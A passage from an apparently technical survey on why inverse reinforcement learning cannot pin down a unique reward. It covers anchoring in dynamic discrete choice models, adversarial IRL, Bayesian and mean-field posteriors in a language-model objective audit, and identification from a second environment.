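Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) turn this into a method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on how much return it gives up, and the method keeps only the rewards that respect all the limits. Adding a demonstrator can therefore never enlarge the set. If rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, a new demonstrator is guaranteed to shrink the set when its limit is below α/Z, where Z is the number of state-action pairs that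 earlier demonstrators visited and α is the discounted share of time that the new one spends on other pairs. For example, if α is 0.2 and Z is 100, the guarantee requires a limit below 0.002. The new information comes from different behaviour, so a longer recording of the same demonstrator wouldn't supply it.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, and they measured how much return the truly optimal policy lost under the learned reward. This loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy method that pooled the same data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The researchers also trained a small language model to score sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools, using demonstrators that each knew one tool. The model scored the correct sequence higher than a nearly correct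 one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent of the time with five.

The grid experiment shows that the learned reward supports the right behaviour in the environment where the demonstrators acted, which is a weaker result than recovering the true reward. A constant reward has zero loss and stays in the set of rewards that fit, no matter how many demonstrators there are. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues select the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy.

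The limits are also assumptions, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. In the grid, Kim and colleagues set every limit to 0.1. Where the real values are unknown, they suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring validation performance. But as with held-out presses in the two-room building, validation in the same environment can't detect whether the tightening has excluded the true reward.

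## Engine replacement and adversarial IRL: two ways to pick one reward

Applied researchers usually want one reward with error bars, not a set of rewards. Economists who work with dynamic discrete choice models get one by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Adversarial IRL, a machine-learning method, gets one by requiring the reward to depend only on the state. Both approaches can give very precise estimates, but they give different rewards in the two-room building.

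### Rust's bus engines

In 1987 the economist John Rust studied when to replace a bus engine. The state is the engine's mileage x. Keeping the engine means paying its operating cost, c(x). Replacing it costs φ(x) plus the operating cost of a new engine, c(0), and resets the mileage. With the usual random shocks to each option's payoff, the replacement decisions follow the soft-optimal model.

Rust searched over a small number of cost parameters. For each candidate set of values, he solved the equations for Q and V, then computed the probability of the recorded decisions. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed how to avoid solving the equations again for every candidate by starting from the observed frequency of each choice.

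The records give one replacement probability per mileage level, but the model has two payoffs per level, one for keeping the engine and one for replacing it. To determine both payoffs, Rust assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that operating cost is zero at zero mileage (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021, *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*).

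These two assumptions rule out potential shaping. A potential Φ would add Φ(x) − γE[Φ(x')] to the payoff of replacing at mileage x. Since replacement resets the mileage, the expected term is the same for every x, and the replacement cost stays constant only if Φ is constant. A nonzero constant Φ would change the operating cost at zero mileage, which Rust had fixed at zero. If c(x) can take any shape, the assumptions fit every possible pattern of replacements, so they cannot be tested against the records. They may still be false because, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out, the old engine's resale value may depend on its mileage, which would make the true replacement cost depend on mileage too.

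### From choice frequencies to a reward

The textbook version of this approach uses an anchor action, an action a₀ whose reward the analyst sets to a known value, usually zero, in every state. Kang gives the proof that an anchor determines all the other rewards. It starts from the logarithms of the choice probabilities, which give differences in long-run value:

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀)

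The anchor then supplies the missing level. Its immediate reward is zero, so Q(s,a₀) is just the discounted value of the next state. Under the soft-optimal model Q(s,a₀) also equals V(s) + log π(a₀|s). Equating the two gives

V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s')]

where s' is the state that follows the anchor action. Every term except V is observable, and because γ is less than 1 the equation has only one bounded solution. With V known, the reward of any action follows:

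r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

Suppose the analyst anchors the reward for button a at zero in both rooms of the two-room building. The agent presses a with probability 0.289, and −log 0.289 is 1.241. Button a leads to room A, so V(A) = 1.241 + 0.9V(A), which gives V(A) = 12.41. The equation for room B has the same right-hand side, so V(B) is also 12.41. The reward for pressing b is then −0.341 + 12.41 − 11.17, or 0.9, in either room.

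This is R2, the reward for an agent that likes pressing b. The calculation returns R2 even if the agent's true reward is R1, which gives 1 for each step in room B whichever button the agent presses. An analyst who knew this could anchor button a at 0 in room A and at 1 in room B, and the same calculation would then return R1.

### What a confidence interval around a normalised reward covers

For a long time, researchers who wanted standard errors had to assume a simple formula for the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) removes that requirement, allowing any bounded reward and estimating the policy with flexible machine-learning methods.

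They start from the fact that log π(a|s) is itself a reward that produces the observed policy, with V equal to zero everywhere. In the two rooms, this reward is R2 minus 1.241. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so log π gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment at the same discount factor, without an anchor.

To obtain the reward itself, the analyst has to add a normalisation, a condition that selects one member of the equivalence class. van der Laan and colleagues use conditions of the form

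Σₐ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

where the analyst chooses the weights ν, which sum to 1 in each state, and the values g. An anchor puts all the weight on one action. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the two rooms, that choice also gives R2, shifted by a constant.

Flexible methods estimate the policy with a bias that can shrink more slowly than 1/√n, which would make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow or put them in the wrong place. A correction calculated from the data cancels the leading part of this bias. The corrected estimate has an error of order 1/√n and an approximately normal distribution if the preliminary estimates converge fast enough. For the policy, the error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in the value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95 per cent intervals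 contained the target in 97 per cent of 300 repetitions. With smaller samples, coverage was between 90 and 94 per cent.

These intervals account for sampling error in the policy and transition probabilities. Over repeated samples, about 95 per cent of them contain the value from the one reward that fits the behaviour and satisfies the normalisation. That reward is the agent's own only if the normalisation, the discount factor and the soft-optimal model are all correct.

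The two-room building shows how misleading the intervals can be if we forget this. With button a anchored at zero, 10,000 presses give an interval of about 0.90 ± 0.05 for the immediate reward of pressing b instead of a in room B. A million presses narrow it to about 0.90 ± 0.005, even though the correct value is zero if R1 is the true reward.

The same dependence appears in real data on sick leave. van der Laan and colleagues reconstructed 731 episodes of acute illness from a 1987 US survey. On each day of illness, an employed person chose whether to work and whether to see a physician. They fixed the reward for working without a visit at zero in every state and repeated the analysis with three discount factors. The table gives some of their estimates, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The first two rows are rewards at the onset of illness.

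| Quantity | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying home, no visit | 0.18 (−0.08 to 0.43) | 0.46 (0.15 to 0.77) | 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) |
| Working, with a visit | −1.51 (−1.90 to −1.12) | −1.32 (−1.78 to −0.86) | −1.05 (−1.62 to −0.48) |
| Change in value if visits in the first three days are impossible | 0.38 (0.31 to 0.46) | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | 0.41 (0.29 to 0.53) |

The estimated reward for staying home at γ = 0.99 lies well outside the interval for γ = 0.90. Each interval is computed as if its discount factor were known, although Magnac and Thesmar showed that choices alone do not reveal it. The last row compares two policies in one environment, so it doesn't depend on the anchor, and here it hardly depends on the discount factor either.

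The choice of anchor affects the first two rows. Setting the reward for working without a visit to zero in every state implies that going to work feels the same on the worst day of an illness as on the last. If working is more unpleasant on the worst day, the difference shows up in the estimated rewards of the other actions.

### Is an anchor a harmless normalisation?

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it fixes the location of the reward without limiting which preferences the model can represent. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, cites the same device as an example of a normalisation that is "famously not free".

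Gao defines a normalisation as a rule that selects exactly one member of each equivalence class. An anchor is a normalisation because, for every policy with positive probabilities, exactly one reward both fits the policy and gives the anchor action zero. Kang is therefore right that an anchor never affects the fit. But Gao also proves that the data can determine a quantity, whatever the true reward is, only if that quantity is the same for every member of each class. Any other quantity gets its apparent precision from the normalisation. He compares this to reporting a rise from 1°C to 11°C as a percentage, which is 1,000 per cent in Celsius, 53 per cent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 per cent in Kelvin because each scale puts zero in a different place.

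The word "location" understates the anchor's effect. In a one-off choice, where γ = 0, shaping adds the same number to every action's reward in a state, so fixing that number doesn't affect comparisons between actions. In a dynamic problem, the anchor fixes one number for each state. Because actions lead to different states, all but one of these numbers affect how rewards compare with one another.

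An anchor is harmless when the analyst uses the reward to predict behaviour or rank policies in the old environment, but it is an assumption as strong as any other when the analyst uses the reward to make claims about what the agent values.

### When a wrong anchor changes a forecast

Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out which forecasts depend on the anchor. In one example, a firm decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays an entry cost when it enters and a fixed cost while it stays, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Economists rarely have data on these amounts, so they commonly set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

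Each choice amounts to potential shaping. Let the potential be p if the firm was active last period and zero otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.95, shaping raises the scrap value by p, raises the entry cost by 0.95p and lowers the fixed cost by 0.05p. Setting the scrap value to zero requires p = −10, and setting the fixed cost to zero requires p = 110. The table gives the resulting costs and the probability that an inactive firm enters when demand is at its middle level.

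| | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Entry now | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Entry after a subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Entry after a 10 per cent cut in the entry cost | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Entry after a change in how demand evolves | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

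A subsidy of 0.9 adds the same amount to all three versions of the firm's payoff, so they still differ only by shaping and all three forecasts agree. A 10 per cent cut in the entry cost also reduces the true cost by 0.9, but it reduces an entry cost of 113.5 by 11.35. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so the firm is paid to enter. A 10 per cent cut shrinks that payment, so the model predicts less entry when the cut actually increases entry.

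This problem affects Rust's own forecast of how demand for new engines would respond to their cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the cost rises by a percentage, the predicted demand depends on the assumptions Rust used to identify the costs.

New transition probabilities are the main concern in IRL. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P₀ the matrix under the anchor. Shaping by Φ changes the rewards of action a by (I − γP_a)Φ and those of the anchor by (I − γP₀)Φ. The matrix

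(I − γP_a)(I − γP₀)⁻¹

therefore converts a change in the anchor's rewards into the matching change for action a. If only the transitions change, every reward in the old class predicts the same new behaviour exactly when this matrix stays the same for every action. That rarely happens. Swapping the two buttons in the two-room building replaces the matrix with its inverse. An agent with reward R1 would then press b 28.9 per cent of the time, whereas the anchored estimate, R2, still predicts 71.1 per cent.

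The change in demand in the last row of the table is an exception. The economist in this example knows the firm's variable profits and assumes that its costs don't vary with demand. The remaining potential depends only on whether the firm was active, so new demand patterns don't affect the shaping term. A change in how the firm's own state responds to its choices would alter that term. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki made such a change in a similar model in 2014 and, according to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, got predictions in the wrong direction.

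Competition makes forecasts even more fragile. A firm's decisions depend on its rivals' behaviour in much the same way as they depend on transition probabilities. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that, as a result, even the effect of a fixed subsidy is no longer identified.

An anchor can be tested only with another kind of data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues did this for a model of American farmland in which owners choose each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had assumed that leaving land out of crops cost nothing, whatever the field's history. They used the resale prices of fields as a measure of V, which removes the need for an anchor, and rejected the assumption. They estimated that switching out of crops in the year after a crop cost about $2,380 an acre on average. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response of land use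 to crop returns. But they make different predictions, sometimes in opposite directions, about what happens when the cost of replanting rises, as it might under a fertiliser tax. The test assumes that the price of a field equals its value to a farmer.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine proposed adversarial IRL to learn rewards that still work after the environment changes. They let training separate the reward from the shaping term, so the analyst does not need an anchor. Kang describes the method and the conditions under which the separation succeeds.

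Training alternates between a classifier and a policy. The classifier looks at a transition from s to s' under action a and estimates the probability that it came from the expert and not from the current policy π:

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s))

The score f has the form of a reward with a shaping term:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward and h the value function. The policy then trains with the classifier's log-odds, f − log π, as its reward, which is higher for transitions that look like the expert's. If the policy matches the expert, the best classifier can do no better than chance, so D = 1/2 everywhere. That requires exp f = π, so f(s,a,s') = log π(a|s).

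At its optimum, the classifier has thus learned the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities, which an economist could have estimated by counting. Any further knowledge about the reward must come from the form of f. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic. Then log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Write Δ for h − V and δ for g − r. Subtracting the true equation from the learned one leaves

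δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0

for every transition that can occur. The first two terms don't depend on the action. If two actions lead from s to different states, Δ must therefore be equal at those two states. When a chain of such pairs links all the states, Δ is a constant c everywhere, and δ = (1 − γ)c. The learned g is then the true reward plus a constant.

### What returns when a condition fails

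This argument needs a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, connected and covered states, and an exact optimum.

If g can depend on the action as well as the state, every possible shaping term comes back, because for any h the analyst can choose a g that makes f exactly equal to log π. Restricting g to the state when the true reward also depends on the action leads to a different error, in which the method may still fit perfectly but return a state-only reward from the true reward's equivalence class.

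When transitions are random, the score f varies with the next state but log π(a|s) does not, so there may be no g and h that satisfy the equation. A later variant of the method removes this mismatch by replacing h(s') with its average under an estimated model of the transitions. But the equation then only requires the average of Δ to be the same for every action, which is possible even when Δ varies between states. For example, a building might have rooms A, B and C, where every room has one button that leads to B and another that leads to A or C with equal probability. If Δ is −1 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C, its average is zero for both buttons, so adding Δ to the rooms' rewards does not change the agent's behaviour. The behaviour therefore doesn't determine how the rewards of A and C compare, even if the reward depends only on the state.

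Connection can fail even if the agent visits every state. Suppose a lift takes the agent to the other floor of a building after every step, and the agent chooses only which room to enter there. The agent never chooses between rooms on different floors, so Δ can take one constant value upstairs and another downstairs. The demonstrations show which rooms the agent prefers on each floor but not which floor it prefers. Coverage is a similar requirement. For example, if the agent can never return to its starting room, h and the reward are both unconstrained there.

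The derivation starts from f = log π, which need not hold if the optimum is inexact, either because the policy has not matched the expert or because the classifier is too simple to represent the best answer. Longer training or a larger network might correct this, but neither would fix the other failures, which persist at a perfect optimum with unlimited demonstrations.

### The same presses, two estimates

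The two-room building has deterministic transitions, each room can follow either room, and the agent uses both buttons in both rooms. Whichever reward is true, adversarial IRL returns R1 plus a constant at an exact optimum, and anchoring button a at zero returns R2. The smallest-norm rule would give a third answer, between them. With enough presses, both estimates are very precise, but at least one is wrong.

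By Gao's definition, the state-only condition is a restriction rather than a normalisation, because some equivalence classes contain no state-only reward. Demonstrations can sometimes provide evidence against it, though not in this example, whereas an anchor can't be tested with demonstrations. The state-only condition is also risky under exact optimality, because tiny errors in the transition probabilities can greatly change the set of state-only rewards that fit.

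Measuring the reward directly could show whether R1 or R2 is true, which observing more presses cannot do. Van der Laan and colleagues note that if a separate dataset records rewards for actions drawn from the reference policy ν, the analyst can estimate g(s) from it instead of assuming a value. In the two-room example, measuring the agent's reward for pressing a in each room would be enough. Equal rewards would support R2, and a reward one unit higher in room B would support R1.

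## A Bayesian audit of a language model's objective

An anchor action or a state-only class fixes one reward before any data arrive. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, instead uses a probability distribution over rewards. The analyst starts with a prior distribution and multiplies each reward's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations under that reward. The products, rescaled to sum to 1, form the posterior. Rewards that fit equally well have the same likelihood, so the posterior should stay spread over them however many demonstrations there are.

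In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models to help auditors check what objective training has given a model. They report that the posterior narrows over successive rounds of evidence and take this as direct evidence that ambiguity about the reward is falling.

### How the audit works

Each audit compares two versions of a language model. The baseline is the original, and the expert is a copy that Bou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to avoid toxic text. A separate toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they know the true objective. A penalty kept the expert from drifting too far from the baseline. Both versions continue the same prompts by about 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which gives one pair of completions per prompt. The models range from Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). A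 second set of tests replaces the toxicity classifier with a model that scores helpfulness.

The inferred reward of a completion o is a weighted sum w·f(o). The features f(o) are the language model's internal states averaged over the completion, and they stay fixed while the method learns the weights. If x is the expert completion's features minus the baseline completion's, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the expert's completion is the preferred one:

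p = 1/(1 + exp(−α w·x))

where α is a fixed constant. The prior treats the weights as independent and normal, with mean zero and equal variances. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a convenient family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Their family, called mean-field, gives each weight its own mean and variance but allows no correlations between weights.

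They split the pairs into five equal parts and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. After each round they compute the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which for uncorrelated weights is the sum of the logarithms of their variances. The log-determinant fell in every round. The table gives its final values, along with the share of pairs in which the expert's completion had the higher inferred reward. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 features and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096.

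| Model and task | Log-determinant | Per weight | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity, single round | −196 | −0.10 | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity, five rounds | −897 | −0.44 | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity | −1,285 | −0.31 | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, helpfulness | −778 | −0.38 | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | −1,184 | −0.29 | 72.9% |

Bou and colleagues read the drop from −196 to −897 at similar accuracy as a sign that sequential updating improves identifiability and not just fit. They also read the larger model's lower totals as a sign that its reward is more identifiable, but those totals sum twice as many weights. On the toxicity task, if the prior variance is 1, the average weight lost about 35 per cent of its variance in the smaller model and 27 per cent in the larger one.

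A total also doesn't show how the narrowing is distributed across the weights. With the same prior, −897 could mean that 200 weights had their variances cut to about a ninetieth of their prior values while the other 1,848 kept their prior variances.

### What changes between rounds

All five rounds use the same two model versions, prompt source, features and likelihood. Only the sample of pairs changes, so each round adds more of the same kind of evidence. New pairs can still identify new directions early on, as new observations do in a regression with more weights than observations. This stops once the pairs cover every direction in which the two versions' completions differ.

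Splitting the data into rounds adds no information either. Exact Bayesian updating multiplies likelihoods, and the product is the same whether the analyst multiplies them all at once or in five groups. If the single-round run used all the pairs, the gap between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation or the optimiser. The optimiser took 3,000 steps per round, so it took five times as many in the sequential run. If the single-round run used only a fifth of the pairs, the gap may reflect the sequential run's larger sample.

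The log-determinant would also have fallen whatever the pairs contained. Setting the derivative of the variational objective with respect to each variance to zero gives

1/vᵢ(after) = 1/vᵢ(before) + α² Σ xᵢ² E[p(1 − p)]

where vᵢ is the variance of weight i, the sum runs over the pairs in the round, and E averages over the fitted distribution of weights. Nothing on the right can be negative. Once the optimiser has converged, no weight can have a larger variance after a round than before it.

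If someone swapped the expert's and baseline's completions at random in half the pairs, the posterior over the weights would narrow around zero. It would generally narrow faster than before, because p would stay near one half, where p(1 − p) is largest. With this likelihood and this family of distributions, a widening posterior could only mean that the optimiser had not finished. Bou and colleagues instead say that it would warn of conflicting evidence or a misspecified reward.

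### What a posterior can learn about c

Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, supply the theory needed to interpret a narrowing posterior. They split a model into a part that the data identify and a part that they don't. In the two-room building, the identified part is ℓ, the log-odds of pressing b. The unidentified part is c, which runs from 0 if the agent cares only about being in room B to 1 if it cares only about pressing the button. The demonstrations D depend on ℓ alone, so

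p(ℓ, c | D) = p(ℓ | D) · p(c | ℓ)

The data change only the first factor. The second is the conditional prior, the analyst's original belief about c for each value of ℓ. Moon and Schorfheide trace this observation to Joseph Kadane's 1974 work.

If c and ℓ are independent under the prior, the posterior for c equals its prior at every sample size. For example, if the prior for c is uniform between 0 and 1 and the prior for ℓ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then after a million presses the standard deviation of ℓ is about 0.002, but c is still uniform. The log-determinant has fallen from −2.5 to −14.7, entirely because of ℓ.

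If the prior links the two parts, as the Auditor's kind of prior does, learning ℓ does change beliefs about c. Suppose the reward in the two-room building is a weight for being in B plus a weight for pressing b, with independent normal priors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on both weights. With unlimited presses, the observer learns that 0.9 times the room weight plus the button weight equals 0.9. The mean of the room weight then moves from 0 to 0.45, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.74 and no further.

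The corresponding posterior for c has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.74. The mean is again the smallest-norm answer, because a normal prior centred on zero favours small weights, and it depends on feature scale in the same way. But this posterior does represent the ambiguity, since R1 (c = 0) and R2 (c = 1) both lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

### Posteriors without correlations

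The mean-field approximation removes this remaining spread. When the demonstrations fix only a weighted sum of two weights, a higher value of one requires a lower value of the other, so the weights are strongly correlated in the posterior. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, derive the best uncorrelated approximation to a correlated normal distribution. It has the correct mean, but it gives each weight the variance it would have if all the other weights were known exactly.

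In the two-room building, an observer who knew the button weight could work out the room weight from the presses. The approximation therefore gives very low uncertainty for both weights. The table uses a normal approximation to the likelihood and the prior described above for both weights.

| Presses | True standard deviation of room weight | Mean-field standard deviation | True log-determinant | Mean-field log-determinant |
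|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.24 | −3.6 | −5.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.025 | −8.2 | −15.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.74 | 0.0025 | −12.8 | −24.3 |

The true log-determinant falls without limit even though the posterior stays exactly as wide as the prior in one direction. The mean-field version falls almost twice as fast and makes both weights appear precisely known. After a million presses, an observer using the mean-field approximation would report c = 0.55 with a standard deviation of about 0.002, and would reject both R1 and R2.

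Margossian and Saul prove that, for normal distributions, the mean-field approximation never overstates a variance or the log-determinant, and that it understates them whenever there are correlations. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) connects the problem to unidentified directions in neural networks. It shows that when some parameter changes leave the likelihood unchanged, the posterior has a shape that a mean-field normal distribution approximates badly.

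The size of this effect in the Auditor depends on how strongly its features are correlated. An auditor could measure it by fitting a normal approximation with a full covariance matrix, which is practical for 2,048 weights, and then comparing the posterior variance with the prior variance in each direction. A ratio close to 1 would mean that the pairs barely constrain the weights in that direction.

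### What the retraining test adds

Bou and colleagues also test the inferred reward by retraining the baseline with it. With the posterior mean from round 1, Llama-3.2-1B learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the means from later rounds, its text was fluent and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. This is good evidence that the estimate improved after the first round, but it concerns only the posterior's mean, not its width. The retraining also started from the same baseline that had supplied half of each pair.

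In another test, the variance of a completion's inferred reward had a correlation of 0.989 with the completion's distance from the training data. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that the variance reflects real ambiguity about the reward. But with uncorrelated weights, the variance is Σ vᵢfᵢ(o)², which would grow as the features move away from their average of zero even if the posterior were still equal to the prior. The variance is still useful for detecting unusual inputs. It identified completions of prompts with irrelevant keywords inserted far better than a toxicity score did.

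The one-step design avoids potential shaping, because nothing follows a completion. It has a different blind spot. Suppose the expert's training reached the exact optimum for reward R with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the baseline. Then

log π_E(o) − log π_B(o) = R(o)/β − K

where π_E and π_B are the probabilities that the expert and the baseline give to completion o, and K depends only on the prompt. With unlimited pairs and rich enough features, the Bradley-Terry fit recovers this difference. Any tendency that the expert inherited from the baseline is present in both terms on the left and cancels. The audit can therefore recover the reward that the extra training added, but more pairs won't reveal an objective that both versions share. For an auditor who wants to know what a model is "truly trying to achieve", as Bou and colleagues put it, that is a serious omission.

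### Credible intervals inside the identified set

Even an exact posterior can look more certain than the data warrant. Under the earlier uniform prior for c between 0 and 1, a 90 per cent credible interval (one containing 90 per cent of the posterior probability) could run from 0.05 to 0.95. It would exclude both R1 and R2, although both fit any number of presses perfectly. If R1 were true, the interval would exclude it in every repetition of the experiment.

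Moon and Schorfheide show that this is a general feature of partially identified models. In their simplest example, the data determine a number φ, and the quantity of interest can lie anywhere between φ and φ + λ, where λ is known. As the sample size n grows, the posterior for that quantity approaches its conditional prior given φ, evaluated at the estimated φ, with an error of order 1/√n. Credible sets can therefore lie strictly inside the estimated identified set, which contains all values compatible with the estimate. A frequentist confidence set must cover every value in the true identified set with the stated probability, so it extends slightly beyond the estimated one. In ordinary problems, where the data eventually determine a single value, credible and confidence sets agree in large samples.

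In Manski's survey, the share of households in debt was between 40 and 60 per cent. A uniform prior on the share in debt among households that did not answer would give a 90 per cent credible interval of 41 to 59 per cent, even with an unlimited sample. A prior belief that most of them resembled the households that answered would give a much narrower interval.

Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing an estimate of the identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside any credible set. For the two-room building, an analyst might report that every c from 0 to 1 fits and that they considered these values equally likely in advance. For a language model, the equivalent would be a list of the directions that the pairs do not constrain, with the prior variance along each.

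### Averaging over the rewards that fit

A posterior over rewards can also be used to choose behaviour in a new environment. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the policy with the smallest average loss across a bounded part of the feasible set. They show that planning with the average reward, or centroid, of that part produces this policy.

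The average depends on how the set of rewards is bounded. A common choice is to treat all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this favours some policies, because more of those rewards lead to them than to others. They instead bound the long-run values and the amounts by which actions fall short of those values, which gives every policy equal weight. For soft-optimal agents, it gives equal weight to every policy whose action probabilities all exceed a chosen minimum. They use this distribution only to make a choice when nothing else is known, and don't claim that real rewards follow it.

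For a soft-optimal expert, the centroid is log π(a|s), up to scale and an added constant, because the bounds on V are symmetric around zero and V averages to zero in every state. In the two-room building, this is again R2, where c = 1. With the smallest bounds that Lazzati and Metelli suggest, the average is taken over values of c from about −53 to 55. More demonstrations make the estimate of the centroid more precise, but the centroid does not show how wide that range is.

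Their simulations show that giving every policy equal weight still favors some explanations of a policy over others. On a grid of 100 squares, an expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. When the researchers reversed the arrow controls, the centroid produced a policy for replaying the expert's button presses, even though these now led left. That policy is right for an agent rewarded for pressing the right arrow, but wrong for one rewarded for reaching a square on the right.

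In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) keep the full distribution. Their method fits a correlated normal distribution to the Q values and converts it into a distribution over rewards. They consider the correlations crucial because adding a constant to all the Q values in a state leaves the likelihood unchanged, and a mean-field approximation would make the distribution too narrow along such directions. A separate term in the training objective keeps the distribution of rewards close to the prior wherever the demonstrations don't shift it.

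The method therefore relies on the prior for rewards along unidentified directions. With independent normal priors for the four rewards in the two-room building, the exact posterior for c would again have mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.74, however many presses the observer recorded. This answer is no closer to the truth than the Auditor's would be, but it comes with an error bar that is valid for anyone who accepts the prior.

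Bajgar and colleagues tested their error bars on 100 random grid worlds, using five short demonstrations in each. Their 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier variational method that kept only a single estimate of the Q values. The true rewards were drawn at random from a normal distribution. If the prior matches that distribution, exact intervals have the right coverage on average, even along directions that the data do not constrain. The test therefore shows that the approximation is accurate, but it does not show that the prior would suit a real demonstrator.

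They also use the posterior to decide which starting state to request the next demonstration from. In grid worlds this worked nearly as well as a much slower method that samples from the exact posterior. Choosing starting states helps when some states lack data, but it would not help with c.

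## Adding a second environment instead of more demonstrations

The value of c is 0 for an agent that values being in room B (reward R1) and 1 for an agent that likes pressing button b (reward R2). In the two-room building, more presses made the log-odds more precise but gave no information about c. After the building is rewired, a few hundred presses are enough to determine c.

### Swapping the buttons

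Suppose someone swaps the wires, so that b now leads to A and a leads to B. The agent knows about the change and keeps the same reward, which is 1 − c for each step in B and 0.9c for each press of b. The two rooms still differ in value only by the immediate payment, so V(B) − V(A) = 1 − c. Pressing b now costs the agent that difference one step later, and the log-odds of b become

0.9c − 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9(2c − 1).

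In the original building the two terms had the same sign and added up to 0.9 for every c. Now they have opposite signs. An agent with R1 presses b with probability 0.289, and an agent with R2 still presses it with probability 0.711.

An observer who already knows the log-odds in the original building can estimate c from the share of b presses in the rewired one. The uncertainty about c is now ordinary estimation variance. When R1 is true, the standard error after n presses is about 1.23/√n, or 0.12 after 100 presses and 0.012 after 10,000.

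The next table gives approximate expected squared errors for the room-and-button class, on the same scale as before. With one building, the observer still needs the smallest-norm rule to choose a reward, but data from two buildings determine the reward up to an added constant.

| Presses in the original building | Presses in the rewired building | Error if R1 is true | Error if R2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
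| 10,000 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

### Why only a constant remains

Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in the original building differ by a shaping term with some potential Φ. If they also produce the same behaviour in the rewired building, their difference must be a shaping term there too, perhaps with another potential Ψ. For each room s, this gives two equations:

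Button a: Φ(s) − 0.9Φ(A) = Ψ(s) − 0.9Ψ(B)

Button b: Φ(s) − 0.9Φ(B) = Ψ(s) − 0.9Ψ(A)

Subtracting the equation for button a in room A from the equation for button a in room B cancels the terms for the next room and leaves Φ(B) − Φ(A) = Ψ(B) − Ψ(A). Subtracting the equation for b from the equation for a in the same room gives Φ(B) − Φ(A) = Ψ(A) − Ψ(B). The difference Φ(B) − Φ(A) therefore equals both Ψ(B) − Ψ(A) and its negative, so it is zero. Φ has the same value in both rooms, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

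The second building also makes the model partly testable. In one building, the room-and-button class can fit any behaviour that uses both buttons. Two buildings give four log-odds, but the reward has only three free parameters besides the constant. The model therefore implies that the swap changes the log-odds of b by the same amount in both rooms. If the swap lowered the log-odds by 1.8 in room B but left them unchanged in room A, no reward in the class would fit.

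### Different discount factors and transitions

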